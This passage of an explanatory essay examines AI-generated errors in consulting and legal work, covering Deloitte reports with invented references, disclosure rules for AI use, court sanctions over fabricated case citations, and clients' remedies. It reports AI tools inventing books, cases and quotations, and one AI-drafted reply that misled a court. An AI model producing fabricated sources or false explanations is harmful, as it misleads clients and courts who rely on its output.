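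Searching for a replacement source afterwards is also a problem because the firm already knows which answer it needs. On a well-studied question, a motivated researcher can nearly always find a paper that agrees. A replacement found this way is evidence that the claim is defensible, but very weak evidence that anyone weighed the research before making it.

The defense is weakest in Newfoundland and Labrador. The *Independent* found that Deloitte had used the made-up papers in its cost-effectiveness analyses, which compare what a measure costs with what it achieves. Any number taken from a paper that doesn't exist has to be replaced, and the new number may differ. Suppose, hypothetically, that the province pays 100 nurses C$20,000 each to stay, at a total cost of C$2 million. If the bonuses persuade an extra 10 nurses to stay, based on a figure in a cited paper, each one costs C$200,000. If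 the figure in real research is 5, each costs C$400,000, and the province might do better to spend the money on training. Deloitte's corrections may not have changed any results in this way, and it could show this by publishing each invented paper next to its replacement, with the figure taken from each.

If the 16-fold return in the Western Australian study was based on the wrong total cost of A$399 million, correcting it to A$659 million would cut the return to slightly under 10-fold. That is still a very good investment, so the recommendation would hold. It depends much more on the estimated benefits, and critics of the study complained of flawed assumptions and "nice round numbers".

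The wrong total may also have affected nothing. A proper spreadsheet formula would have added the figures correctly, so a total that is off by A$260 million suggests that a person retyped them or that a language model wrote the table. In that case, the spreadsheet may be sound and only the appendix wrong. The government could find out by asking for the spreadsheet, entering a different cost and seeing whether the result changes.

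Each client could ask for something just as specific. Deloitte's explanation in Australia is unusually easy to test, because Deloitte says its staff gave the AI tools a complete source list and a prepared summary of the Amato case. Those files should still exist. If the source list contains a real work by Crawford where the report cites an invented book, the formatting step garbled a genuine reference, as Deloitte says. Crawford had published blog posts with titles like those of the invented books, which gives this account some support. If the list contains nothing by her, the invention happened earlier, during the research.

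The footnote to one of those books also cites pages 47 to 49. This implies that someone opened the book, so a client could reasonably ask who read those pages.

Who does the retesting also matters. In Australia, the review that found the conclusions unaffected was called independent, but Deloitte's own chief risk officer directed it. Western Australia's government repeated what it had been told. Wellington's council is the only one of the four clients known to have recalculated a result. Its recalculation cut the surplus from 330 posts to 284, or by 14%, before anyone had dealt with the other assumptions. The council had an interest in a lower number, since the cuts would fall on its own staff, and most of the surplus remained after the correction. But if it had dismissed 330 people based on the original figures, it would have dismissed at least 46 too many by its own later count.

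### Mistakes that a person could have made

Wellington's errors aren't much evidence for or against the mayor's view of AI. Analysts were counting vacant posts twice and using out-of-date figures long before language models existed. Treating every job with "project" in its title as a duplicate looks like a rule that a tired consultant might put into a spreadsheet, but an AI system asked to find duplicate roles could easily come up with it too.

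How much an error reveals about whether a person or an AI made it depends on how much more often one makes it than the other. Suppose, with hypothetical numbers, that the council initially thinks a person and an AI are equally likely to have done the analysis. If 5% of both human and AI analyses contain a double count, finding one doesn't change the odds. But if 10% of the reference lists that AI prepares include an invented book, compared with only 0.1% of those that people prepare, finding one moves the odds from even to 100 to 1 in favor of AI.

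That is why Rudge could be confident after seeing a few titles. People misremember titles and copy page numbers wrongly, but short of fraud they rarely make up a whole book by a real colleague. But an invented reference doesn't show whether AI also wrote the analysis, which is what Deloitte Canada and Tomblin Murphy disagree about.

Nobody at Deloitte caught the double-counted posts before the client paid. Whether a person or a language model made the mistake makes little difference to the council's decision about jobs, but it affects what the council should check next. If a person made it, the council should check that person's other spreadsheets. If a language model wrote large parts of the text, the council should also check the quotations, the sources and the one finding that Little praised, that the council's contract management was a "disaster". To find out which happened, the council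 would need the spreadsheets, the drafts and any prompts.

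## What disclosure of AI use tells a client

Deloitte disclosed its use of AI in the Western Australian merger study, which still cited invented sources. On the Australian welfare review, it told the client about the code analysis but not about the tools it later blamed for the invented books. Neither client could tell from the disclosures whether anyone had checked the references.

### Four kinds of statement

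A professional who discloses AI use may be making any of four statements.

A client who receives a bare disclosure, such as "We used AI in preparing this report," learns that the report could contain hallucinations, so searching for the cited sources is worth the time. The client doesn't learn whether the firm used AI to fix commas or to write every chapter. The client also can't conclude that this report is riskier than one from a firm that disclosed nothing, because that firm may have used AI too.

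A task disclosure lists the jobs the firm gave to AI, which helps a client decide what to check. If AI gathered the research, the client should look up the references. If AI summarized interviews, the client should ask what the summaries left out. Deloitte made this kind of disclosure in Western Australia, which gave officials a reason to check the references first. The list may leave out uses the firm doesn't know about, such as an analyst pasting a chapter into a chatbot without telling the partner.

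A check disclosure covers who tested which parts of the work and how, as in "Our librarian found every cited book and read the pages we cite." A client who trusts the firm can infer from this that invented books are very unlikely, and one who doesn't can at least phone the librarian. "A human reviewed all AI output" isn't a check disclosure, because the client can't tell whether the human searched a library catalog for each book or read the chapter for typos.

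A named person who signs off on the work takes responsibility for it. The client learns whom to call and who has something to lose if the work is bad. That risk gives the signer a reason to check the work, but the client doesn't learn whether they did.

Firms can make any of these statements without the others. A barrister may sign an argument without mentioning AI, and a consulting firm may describe its AI tools at length without naming anyone who takes responsibility for the report. A statement of what was checked comes closest to what a client wants to know about expert judgment, but it is incomplete if the checks covered only facts.

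### A disclosure for the hospital report

For the invented report on merging two emergency departments, with its 200 factual claims and 10 judgments, a useful disclosure might read:

> We used an AI system to search for published studies, summarize 40 interviews and draft chapters 2 to 6. Joan Petrie compared all 203 factual claims in the draft with their sources, corrected 14 and deleted 3 that she couldn't trace. She checked claims from interviews against our written notes, not the recordings. Dr. Martin Wells, who ran an emergency department for nine years, made the 10 judgments in Appendix B, where he also gives the main alternative to each. He raised the AI draft's rating of the risk to patients from low to moderate because the draft left out winter demand. Nobody checked whether the AI's search missed relevant studies. Dr. Wells takes responsibility for the report and will answer questions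 about it. We will supply our sources and Ms. Petrie's notes on request.

The hospital group can test several parts of this disclosure. It can ask for Petrie's notes on a claim of its choosing, or ask Wells about winter demand. It also knows that studies may be missing, and could pay a specialist for an hour to look for them.

A client should find it reassuring that 17 of 203 claims were corrected, because it suggests that Petrie checked the draft carefully. If a firm finds nothing wrong in a long AI draft, either the draft was excellent or the checking was poor. Firms may still not want to publish the number of corrections, since it can make their work look sloppy.

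A language model could write a detailed disclosure as easily as it wrote the report. The detail still protects the client, because a firm that invents it has to lie about named people and about notes the client may ask to see.

### What lawyers must tell clients and courts

In the United States, the main guidance on telling clients about AI is the American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, published in July 2024. It interprets model rules that state regulators have mostly adopted in some form, though the opinion itself doesn't bind them. Lawyers must answer truthfully if a client asks about AI, and must disclose it if the client's terms require that. They also have to raise the subject themselves in some situations:

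- The lawyer wants to enter the client's confidential information into a tool that learns from what users type. The client must give informed consent first, and a standard paragraph in the engagement letter isn't enough.
- The use of AI affects how the lawyer sets the fee or whether the fee is reasonable.
- The output will influence a significant decision, for instance because the lawyer is relying on AI to predict how a lawsuit will end.

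The ABA requires lawyers to disclose AI use in significant decisions because clients would want to know whether the lawyer is exercising independent judgment or relying on a tool. This is nearly the same as asking whether the work reflects expert judgment. But the lawyer decides when the duty applies, and a lawyer who has gradually come to approve whatever the AI drafts may sincerely believe that the judgment is her own.

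A lawyer who charges by the hour may charge only for time worked. If she spends 15 minutes giving an AI tool the facts and an hour reviewing the draft, she bills for an hour and a quarter, however long the draft would have taken her to write. Charging the same flat fee for a job that AI has made much faster may also be unreasonable. LLRX's *Artificial Intelligence, ABA Formal Opinion 512 And Access To Justice* welcomes the opinion's guardrails but argues that it "misfires" on fees.

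Courts have gone further than the ABA in some places. The Civil Justice Council's *Use of AI for Preparing Court Documents* (2026), a consultation paper from the body that advises on civil procedure in England and Wales, collects examples:

| Court | What the lawyer must do | Kind of statement |
|---|---|---|
| Federal court, Northern District of Texas | Disclose on a brief's first page that generative AI helped prepare it, and identify the parts if the judge asks | Bare, then task |
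| Judge Arteaga, Eastern District of Pennsylvania | Identify the AI-generated parts, name the tool, explain its use and certify that every citation is accurate | Task and check |
| Supreme Court of New South Wales | State in affidavits that AI did not generate the content; verify the citations in written submissions prepared with AI | Bare (a denial) and check |
| Singapore's courts | Nothing up front, but the court may ask for a declaration that the user followed its guidance | On request |

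Judge Arteaga's order is the most demanding, but its certificate covers only citations, so a lawyer could comply in full and still file an argument that nobody had thought about.

England and Wales mostly rely on the lawyer's sign-off. In October 2025, the judiciary issued guidance telling judges that lawyers who use AI responsibly generally have no reason to mention it, depending on the context. The Civil Justice Council took a similar view of statements of case and skeleton arguments, the documents in which lawyers set out and argue a claim. It saw no need for a further rule if the document names the lawyer who takes professional responsibility for it. Solicitors and barristers already have a duty not to mislead the court, which covers invented cases whether a person or an AI made them up.

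The council gave two other reasons for its position. AI is becoming so built into legal software that lawyers may soon struggle to tell where they used it. And if lawyers have to name the tool, readers might think that responsibility for the content has moved from the lawyer to the tool. The council kept this position in its final report, published in October 2026. According to Local Government Lawyer's *Civil Justice Council calls for new practice direction on AI use*, it recommended no general duty for lawyers to declare AI use or identify their tools.

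Under the same recommendations, people who testify about what they saw or did would have to declare that AI had not "generated or influenced" the substance of their statements, according to *Witnesses of fact and experts "should have to declare AI use" to court* (Legal Futures, 2026). Expert witnesses, such as engineers or doctors whom a party pays for an opinion, could use AI but would have to give enough detail for the other side to test their evidence. These are still proposals to the committee that writes the rules, but *UK judge instructs expert witnesses to be transparent about AI use* (So, 2026) reports that a judge gave this instruction in November 2026.

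Treating witnesses differently from lawyers makes sense. A judge can look up the cases in a legal argument, and the opposing lawyer is paid to attack it, but nobody can look up a witness's memory. An expert's opinion is harder to check than a legal argument but easier to check than a memory. In a 2025 survey of 525 expert witnesses that the Civil Justice Council cites, 20% had already used AI in that role. In one Minnesota case, an expert who drafted his report with AI accidentally gave the court false information.

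These English proposals concern disclosure to the court. A client who wants to know whether a solicitor used AI has to ask, or rely on the solicitor's general duty to ensure clients can make informed decisions about their case.

### Disclosure in government and corporate contracts

Clients who buy consulting have no judge to make rules for them, so they have to write disclosure into the contract.

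*PPN 017* (2025), a UK government procurement policy note, gives departments optional questions for suppliers. One asks whether the bidder used AI to write its bid, and has a yes/no box to confirm that somebody checked the AI's text for accuracy. Another asks whether and how the supplier will use AI to deliver the service. Departments are not allowed to score the answers.

The checking box is close to useless because the supplier doesn't have to name the checker or describe the check, so a careless bidder can easily tick it. The ban on scoring is more interesting because a supplier loses no marks for admitting that it used AI, and so has little to lose by being honest. *Did you use AI to write this tender? What? Just asking!*, Sanchez-Graells's commentary on an earlier version of the questions, takes a more teasing view.

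Australia's federal government now covers consultants' use of AI in its contract terms. *Appendix A* of the Digital Transformation Agency's plan for AI in the public service set a deadline of the end of 2025 for requiring suppliers on the main consulting panel to declare any planned use of AI. The Department of Finance then rewrote the panel's templates. An agency that asks for a quote now either refuses the use of AI or consents to it. If it consents, the firm must explain which systems it will use, how and to what extent it will use them, and how it will handle data. Under the work order, the firm may use only systems that the agency has approved, must check the quality of their output and must keep detailed records of their use.

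These terms fit the welfare review fairly well. If the department had approved only the code-analysis tool, Deloitte's staff would have broken the contract by asking another AI tool to complete the citations, and the department could then have asked for the records. But the approval applies to systems rather than tasks, and Deloitte says that it used ChatGPT in some form for both the code analysis and the citations. An agency that approves a system for one task should therefore put that task in writing.

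The firm also has to declare its AI use when it quotes for the work, before drafting begins. At that point it can say which tasks it will use AI for, but it can only promise checks. An agency would need a second statement on delivery to learn what the firm's staff actually tested, and that statement could be based on the work order's records.

Hogan Lovells' *Australia's Model Clauses provide framework for AI procurement* dates the current version of the Australian government's model AI clauses to March 2025. Sellers must also keep banned AI systems out of their own supply chains, so the law firm Mallesons advises them to monitor their subcontractors. Government buyers can use a standard clause, quoted in the Oberon Review's *New AI plan for the APS sets out expectations for contractors*, that keeps consultants fully responsible for their work "regardless of whether generative AI is used".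 The clause applies even if the firm doesn't disclose its use of AI.

Private clients can write similar terms into their contracts. The law firm HWL Ebsworth's guide *Rethinking contracts in the AI era* (2026) suggests a clause that forbids the use of AI without the customer's written consent and extends the ban to subcontractors. For customers who consent, it suggests requiring that deliverables be free of material inaccuracies and fabricated sources. A company can put the same terms in its outside-counsel guidelines, which are its standing instructions to law firms. Under Opinion 512, American lawyers must then make any disclosures the guidelines require.

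A total ban on AI may backfire. Maddocks' *Maximising value* (2025), another law firm's guide, reports that most services the Australian government buys from outside suppliers now include some form of AI. A consultant who has agreed to a total ban might break it by running a web search, and a client that makes ordinary work a breach of contract is unlikely to get candid answers about AI use.

### How disclosure affects trust

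Professionals have some reason to fear disclosure. Schilke and Reimann (2025), in *The transparency dilemma*, tested whether people trust someone less after learning that the person used AI, by telling some participants about the AI use and not others. They ran 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants, according to the University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*. The experiments covered writing, analysis and art, and participants judged supervisors, subordinates and professors, among others. Clients trusted graphic designers 20% less when the designers disclosed using AI, and investors trusted a company 18% less when it disclosed AI use in an advertisement.

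Schilke and Reimann attribute the drop in trust to a loss of legitimacy, meaning that people saw work done with AI as less proper. Rewording the disclosure, making it compulsory or telling participants about the AI beforehand didn't prevent the drop. Participants who liked technology and thought AI accurate lost less trust, but they still lost some. Trust fell further when a third party exposed the AI use than when the person disclosed it.

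News readers react similarly. The Darden School of Business' *AI disclosure dilemma* describes two experiments from 2022 in which people believed news less if it carried an AI label, whether the headline was true or false. The label did not help them tell true headlines from false ones.

Clients who can't check the work have good reason to trust it less when a firm discloses that it used AI. The main problem for them is that disclosing only the use of AI lowers their trust equally whether the firm checked every reference or none.

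It is uncertain how far these results apply to professional services. A client who has worked with a law firm for ten years has other reasons to trust it, and a 20% fall in trust may not mean a 20% lower fee. It is also unclear from the University of Arizona account whether the penalty will fade as AI becomes more common.

### Why firms stay silent

If disclosing AI use makes clients trust a firm less, scrupulous firms are worse off for disclosing it and careless firms benefit from keeping quiet. Fees make this worse. A lawyer who bills $400 an hour used to charge $4,000 for a brief that took ten hours. If AI cuts the work to three hours, she may charge $1,200. A client who hears that she used AI on a flat-fee job may well ask for the same discount.

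Even a careful firm with nothing to hide can save money by not disclosing its AI use. Suppose, with invented numbers, that disclosure costs a firm $40,000 in lost work, and that a client's discovery of undisclosed AI use costs it $500,000. Clients usually discover it through an error, as they did with Deloitte's invented books. A careful firm makes few errors and has a 1% chance of discovery, so silence costs it $5,000 on average. A careless firm has a 6% chance, so silence costs it $30,000 on average, which is still less than the cost of disclosure.

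If the penalty for silence rises so that discovery costs $1 million, silence costs the careful firm $10,000 on average and the careless firm $60,000. The careless firm now discloses and the careful one doesn't, so a client who took disclosure as a sign of care would mistake the careless firm for the careful one.

Random inspection avoids this because it catches silent firms whether or not they make mistakes. If the client has a 20% chance of inspecting the firm's AI records, and discovery still costs a firm $500,000, silence costs any firm that used AI at least $100,000 on average, so both firms disclose. The records that Australian agencies now require would make such inspections possible, at least where staff keep them honestly. Even a severe penalty from a court or client has little effect if discovery depends on the firm's own mistakes.

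If every consulting firm must disclose AI use, a firm can lose clients to a silent rival only if that rival breaks the rule. Going by Schilke and Reimann's experiments, clients would still trust firms less for disclosing, but this would no longer put one firm at a disadvantage to another. A mandatory rule also has to define AI use. The Civil Justice Council excludes spelling, transcription and formatting, but Deloitte traced the invented books it cited partly to tools that were formatting citations.

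A client could instead require firms to disclose what checks they did. This takes a careful firm little extra work, because its staff already did the checks and have the notes. A careless firm has to either do the checks, which would take more than 33 hours for the hospital report, or sign a detailed false statement. The requirement therefore puts a greater burden on careless firms than on careful ones, so it can help clients tell them apart.

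In Schilke and Reimann's experiments, reassuring wording did not restore trust. Clients may react better to checks they can test, but the experiments don't show whether they do. A client can make disclosure easier by promising not to mark a firm down for admitting AI use, much as UK departments do when they leave answers about AI use unscored.

### When nearly everyone uses AI

Critics of disclosure rules argue that once nearly all professionals use AI, a client learns almost nothing from a bare statement that it was used. They reason that a statement is informative only if some people could make it truthfully and others couldn't.

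A client learns less from a disclosure of AI use when most consultants use AI. Suppose that 10% of AI-assisted reports contain a serious error, compared with 2% of other reports. If half of all consultants use AI, a client should estimate a 6% chance that a report contains a serious error, and raise that estimate to 10% if the consultant discloses AI use. If 95% of consultants use AI, the estimate is already 9.6% before disclosure and rises only to 10% after it.

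Professions vary in how close they are to that point. Only a fifth of the expert witnesses in the 2025 survey had used AI, so a court still learned something from an expert's disclosure, though the share has probably grown since. Consultants are much closer to that point.

But a credible statement that nobody used AI becomes more informative as AI use spreads. In the example, it lowers the expected rate of serious errors from 9.6% to 2% when 95% of consultants use AI, but only from 6% to 2% when half do. This is a good reason for courts to ask witnesses for such declarations, although a false one is hard to disprove. Disclosing which tasks involved AI also keeps some value even if all consultants use it, because they don't all use it for the same things. It still helps a client to know that AI did the literature search and not the financial model.

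Clients learn the most from disclosures about whether and how work was checked. Suppose everyone uses AI, and serious errors appear in 2% of properly checked reports and 18% of the rest. If half the reports were properly checked, the average is 10%. A client who reliably learns whether a report was properly checked can revise their estimate of its risk of serious error from 10% to 2% or 18%. Learning only that AI was used would leave the estimate at 10%.

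Australia's Department of Finance requires its staff to disclose AI content that no subject-matter expert has checked, but not routine drafts that a staff member has reviewed and approved, according to IDM's *FOI Reveals Finance AI Recordkeeping Rules*. A client could put a similar clause in a consulting contract and require the firm to mark every passage that no qualified person had checked. Unmarked text would then imply that a qualified person had checked it, which is useful as long as the firm's reviewers understand that checking a passage takes more than reading it.

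## Who pays when AI errors reach a client

Suppose a consulting firm promises to mark every passage that no qualified person has checked, and an invented study then turns up in an unmarked passage. The firm has broken its promise, and the client may already have acted on the report. The firm could face five consequences, and the client gets money from only some of them.

| Consequence | Who sets it in motion | Whom it mainly serves | What the client gets |
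|---|---|---|---|
| Court sanction | A judge | The court and the other side | Usually nothing, sometimes a lost case |
| Professional discipline | A regulator | Future clients and the public | Usually nothing |
| Negligence claim | The client | The client | Compensation for losses it can prove |
| Contract remedy or refund | The client | The client | Often part or all of the fee |
| Insurance | The professional, by buying it | The professional, then the client | A better chance of collecting |

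In US federal courts, sanctions mostly come from Rule 11. A lawyer who files a document certifies that reasonable research supports its legal claims. The judge may impose only what is enough to deter similar conduct by the lawyer and others, so the penalty needn't match the client's loss.

Disciplining a professional protects their future clients. California Courts Newsroom's *AI Hallucinations Put Three California Lawyers In State Bar Crosshairs* (2026) reports that two lawyers face formal charges over AI-researched briefs and that a third accepted conditions including a short suspension. Most management consultants don't hold a license that could be suspended.

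A refund is easier to get than damages because the client only has to show that the work fell short of the contract, or embarrass the firm enough that it pays. But refunds rarely exceed the fee, and Deloitte's refund in Australia was well below its fee. Damages for negligence can be much higher, but the client has to prove the loss. Insurance helps the client if the firm couldn't otherwise pay.

### Invented cases in court

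Most of the public evidence comes from courts, where people are paid to look for mistakes. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a federal judge in Manhattan sanctioned two lawyers whose brief cited cases that ChatGPT had made up. *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) reports that appeals courts now quote the judge's remark that a fake opinion is not "existing law".

The leading English decision is *Ayinde v Haringey* (2025), in which a barrister's written argument cited fake cases. Greenberg Traurig's *AI in the Courtroom* says the court referred the lawyers involved to their regulators and made a wasted costs order, which requires lawyers to pay costs their conduct caused. The judgment also says lawyers must check AI research against authoritative sources even if a colleague did the research.

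American penalties have since become heavier and more varied. New York State Bar Association's *Beyond the Mirage* (2026) describes an Oregon lawsuit over a winery in which the plaintiffs' lawyers had to pay $95,000 of the defendants' legal fees, and one of them had to pay another $15,500. In Mississippi, a federal court removed three lawyers from an age discrimination case and made them send its order to the judge in every other case they were handling. Alabama's Supreme Court dismissed an appeal because the brief contained so many hallucinations, though some of its judges thought dismissal was too harsh.

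These penalties can also hurt the client. If a court removes a client's lawyer, the client has to find another and may have to pay for the new one to learn the case. In the Alabama case, the client lost the appeal.

### A default judgment against the client

A client suffered most visibly for its lawyer's AI errors in *Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue*, a New York trademark case that the toy company Flycatcher brought against a group of sellers, including Affable Avenue. In June 2025 Affable's lawyer, Steven Feldman, filed a brief that cited at least 13 nonexistent cases and attributed made-up quotations to eight real ones. Joel MacMull, who represented another defendant, spotted the errors, emailed Feldman a list and gave him a chance to withdraw the brief. When Feldman didn't, MacMull told the judge.

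The judge demanded an explanation. In his reply, Feldman compared himself to the scribes of ancient Ashurbanipal and quoted words from a court decision that did not contain them. In August he submitted another brief, which cited another nonexistent case. Under oath, he said that he had run the first brief through three rounds of AI review and admitted that he had not fully checked the citations himself.

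In *Flycatcher Corp. Ltd v. Affable Avenue LLC*, Judge Failla entered a default judgment against Affable on February 5, 2026, so the company lost without the court deciding whether its defense had merit. She will assess damages after she has dealt with the remaining defendants. She also allowed MacMull to apply to recover his legal fees from Feldman.

Failla relied on a 1962 Supreme Court decision that binds clients to what their lawyers do. Without that rule, a defendant could escape a bad result by blaming its lawyer, and the plaintiff would have to start again. Before a court ends a case this way, it weighs five factors: bad faith, harm to the other side, whether the misconduct is part of a pattern, whether anyone corrected it, and whether it is likely to happen again. The client's knowledge of the misconduct is not one of the factors, and Failla's opinion describes no misconduct by Affable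 itself.

The client, Affable, can presumably still sue its lawyer, Feldman, for malpractice as its remaining remedy, according to *Lawyer's Repeated Filings with AI Hallucinations Lead to Default Judgment Against Client* (2026), a post on the law professors' blog The Volokh Conspiracy.

### Lawyers who thought someone had checked

Feldman kept going after several warnings, which is unusual. Other lawyers simply believed that a check had already happened.

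CalMatters' *State Farm defense lawyers admit AI generated fake cases in LA lawsuit* (August 2026) reported that State Farm's filings in a lawsuit with a former Los Angeles homeowner cited invented cases. The insurer's outside counsel had thought that the AI tool checked its citations. State Farm must be among the most experienced buyers of legal work in the United States, yet it was the homeowner's lawyers who found the errors.

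The law firm Pinsent Masons made a similar mistake within its own chain of review. It was acting for insolvency practitioners, who manage failed companies, in a routine request to take over a colleague's cases. The judge asked what power he had to release the colleague from liability as a liquidator. A junior associate asked an AI program that the firm was piloting, which invented a rule granting that power.

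The program's replies repeatedly included advice to check the wording on the government's legislation website, which would have taken a few minutes. As far as the evidence shows, the associate never did. The partner read the draft letter, assumed the quotation was accurate and approved it. The senior associate gave it only a cursory review because the partner had already looked at it, and did not look up the rule either.

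In *Anthony Malcolm Cork & Anor v Mark Smith* (2026), Judge Mullen was surprised by a rule he had never noticed. He looked it up, found it dealt with something else, and asked the firm where the quoted words came from. A junior associate used an AI program to help write the reply, which claimed the quotation was only a summary of several provisions. Mullen concluded that the firm had misled the court twice.

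Pinsent Masons referred itself to the Solicitors Regulation Authority, the regulator for England and Wales, and agreed to pay its former clients' extra costs, including the cost of hiring new solicitors. Mullen published his criticism and left punishment to the regulator. He considered contempt proceedings against the junior associate but thought them disproportionate.

The clients seem to have fared reasonably well. They got the substance of the order they wanted, and the firm covered their extra costs without a lawsuit. But the sum was probably small, and the firm had a reputation to protect and a judge watching. Mullen also pointed out that nobody opposes this kind of application, so no other lawyer could catch the error. If he had known the rules less well, he might have accepted the first letter.

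### Who answers for a brief that several lawyers signed

When several lawyers work on a document, courts have to decide how to divide the blame for its errors. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* describes a 2025 brief that cited authorities AI had made up. A federal magistrate judge in Delaware found that three lawyers had broken conduct rules but imposed $3,000 sanctions on only two of them. The third was local counsel, a lawyer in the court's area who works with colleagues from elsewhere. He said he had received the brief at the last minute but still took responsibility for its errors.

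The Oregon court was stricter. It made local counsel pay 15% of the $95,000 in fees, or $14,250.

Delaware's leniency has some merit, because a lawyer who expects some credit for admitting an error is more likely to admit it. Mullen similarly wrote that an honest first explanation might have ended the Pinsent Masons matter, apart from the clients' costs. But a client who pays for local counsel may think that a second lawyer has checked the brief. Local counsel have less reason to refuse a brief that arrives too late to read if they can file it and avoid a fine by apologizing.

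Firms and their staff can also share the cost. In a New York case that the state bar association describes, a court fined a junior lawyer and her supervisor $1,000 each and made their firm pay $8,000 in fees and expenses. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes another case, in which the court made one lawyer pay $2,500 for misdescribing real cases and did not penalize the firm.

### What the case counts show

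Damien Charlotin, a researcher who teaches at HEC Paris, keeps a database of court decisions about AI-generated errors. It had 2,334 cases in late November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). Hicks notes that most involve people representing themselves and more than 800 involve licensed lawyers.

The British barrister Matthew Lee tracks UK cases involving AI hallucinations and fake citations. He announced the hundredth entry on October 28 (Lee, 2026, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*). He attributed 64% of the entries to people representing themselves and 18% to lawyers or law firms, with the rest mixed or unclear.

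The two collections seem to be moving in opposite directions. Charlotin logged 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third. By November 23 he had 117 for the fourth, and he mostly credits better AI models and tools for the decline. Lee's total rose in eight weeks from the 76 in *76 UK Cases of AI Hallucinated/False Citations* (2026) to 100. This rise doesn't mean British lawyers are getting worse, because a tracker grows when its author finds decisions, which may be months after the filing. Charlotin's counts for recent quarters may still rise for the same reason.

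Neither collection can give an error rate, because nobody knows how many court documents people draft with AI. Charlotin doesn't think there are that many cases. For lawyers, that view is reasonable, since the United States alone has about 1.3 million lawyers and his database covers dozens of countries.

But the counts include only errors that somebody noticed. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* generally includes a case only if the court found or implied that a party relied on hallucinated material, so it misses errors that the judge overlooked or the lawyers quietly corrected. Lee's tracker also includes suspected and disputed errors, so an entry in it doesn't prove that anyone used AI.

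Both trackers also cover only documents that reached a court or tribunal, so they don't show how often a contract, a tax opinion or a market study contains the same errors. Even in court, the count of invented cases could fall while errors that are harder to see increase. Hicks cites tests in which the strongest models sometimes conceded points unnecessarily or dropped good arguments from earlier filings, and an opponent has no reason to complain about either.

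### What a client has to prove

A client who sues a professional for negligence generally has to prove duty, breach, causation and loss. Suppose a lawyer tells a manufacturer that it may end a supply contract early, and supports the advice with a court decision that AI invented. The manufacturer ends the contract, the supplier sues, and the manufacturer has to pay $600,000.

Clients can easily establish duty here because lawyers owe them reasonable care. Duty is harder to establish for people who relied on the work without hiring the professional. In *Caparo v Dickman* (1990), Britain's highest court held that a company's auditors owed no duty of care to investors who used the audited accounts to decide whether to buy shares. Patients who lose their nearest emergency department because of a bad consulting report would probably have the same difficulty.

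Breach means that the professional fell below the standard of a reasonably competent one. It is fairly easy to prove when a lawyer cites invented cases, because courts say that lawyers must read what they cite. Blaming the software doesn't help much, since a California appeals court held that whoever signs a brief is responsible for its contents whether or not AI was involved, according to Bloomberg Law's *LA Lawyer Sanctioned After Opposing Counsel Claims AI Misuse* (2025). Breach is harder to prove when the fault lies in the reasoning, because competent professionals disagree, and the firm can usually find an expert who would have reached the same view.

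Causation is usually the hardest element. The manufacturer has to show that it would have acted differently with competent advice. The lawyer will look for evidence that a real decision supports the same advice and the supplier won for an unrelated reason, or that the manufacturer was so fed up with late deliveries that it would have ended the contract anyway.

When the negligence happened in a lawsuit, most American courts require the client to show that they would probably have won with a competent lawyer. This requirement can defeat a claim. In *Mata*, the judge dismissed the lawsuit because the passenger had sued too late, so accurate citations would probably not have saved it.

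English courts can compensate a client for losing a real chance of winning. If a claim worth $1 million had a 30% chance of success, the client might recover $300,000 in England. In most American states the client would get nothing, because it would have to show that the claim would probably have succeeded. If Affable sued Feldman, it would have an unusually clear link between his conduct and the judgment against it, but it would still have to show that it would have done better with a competent defense.

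Clients have a harder time recovering losses caused by errors in consulting reports, because organizations rarely act on a report alone. A hospital group that merges two emergency departments after a consultant recommends it may also have been short of money and under pressure from a regulator. If the report's forecast was wrong, the group would still have to show that its board would have voted differently with an accurate one.

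A firm that admits invented references but insists that its findings stand is also preparing to argue that the errors caused no loss, because the findings would have been the same without them. This argument doesn't work against professional discipline. Marshall Dennehey's *Legal Updates for Lawyers' Professional Liability* (2026) describes a Florida lawyer who told an appeals court that her AI citation errors weren't substantive because real Florida cases supported her arguments. The court reported her to the Florida Bar anyway. A client suing over the same errors might well have lost on causation.

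The last element is loss, which is often smaller than it first looks. If staying in the supply contract would have cost the manufacturer $250,000 more than buying elsewhere, the advice cost it $350,000, not $600,000. The client also has to pay to prove every element, usually with an expert witness, so a $50,000 loss may not be worth a lawsuit.

### Clients who sue

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no published decision in which a client won damages for a professional's AI errors, even though there are hundreds of decisions about lawyers' use of AI.

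The Reaves Law Firm in Memphis sued another law firm, Baker Donelson, for malpractice after losing more than $3.6 million in an employment case. According to Bloomberg Law's *Memphis Law Firm Sanctioned Over Repeated Misuse of GenAI Tools* (2026), Reaves has to pay Baker Donelson, although it was the client, because the AI errors were in its own filings.

Timing must explain some of the silence. Malpractice suits can take years, and a client like Affable may not know how much to claim until its damages are known. Firms also settle, often confidentially, and some contracts send disputes to private arbitration. A firm that has delivered an invented source has good reason to offer a refund before the client talks to a lawyer. Most AI errors so far may also have cost clients little, or clients with large losses may not have found the errors. Public records don't show how much each of these factors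 contributes.

### Caps, disclaimers and insurance

A client who can prove all four elements may still recover only part of its loss, because many consulting contracts cap the firm's liability, often at the fee or a small multiple of it. If the hospital group paid $300,000 for its report and lost $5 million on the merger, a cap at the fee would leave it $4.7 million short. English courts can strike out an unreasonable cap in a firm's standard terms, but they are less likely to do so for a large organization that had its own lawyers.

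Lawyers have less freedom to limit their liability. Under the American Bar Association's model rules, a lawyer can't limit malpractice liability in advance unless an independent lawyer represents the client in making that agreement. English solicitors can't cap their liability below the minimum insurance they must carry.

Reliance disclaimers limit who can sue. Consulting firms often state in a report that they prepared it only for the named client and accept no responsibility to anyone else. A bank that lends money based on the report should therefore ask the firm for a letter that lets the bank rely on it. In other disclaimers, firms state that they did not verify information from outside sources. That may be reasonable for the client's own sales figures, but a client who accepts it for published research gives up much of its basis for complaining if the report cites an invented study.

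Professional indemnity insurance, which Americans call malpractice or errors-and-omissions insurance, mainly covers negligence claims. Policies commonly exclude fines and the return of fees, so a firm usually pays for sanctions and refunds itself.

Some insurers now also want to exclude claims arising from AI. In 2025 the American insurer W. R. Berkley drafted an "absolute" AI exclusion for policies that include errors-and-omissions cover. Verisk, which writes standard forms for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026, but these are for general liability policies, which often don't cover professional mistakes. A client should therefore ask whether the firm's professional policy excludes AI claims, since a certificate of insurance may not mention exclusions.

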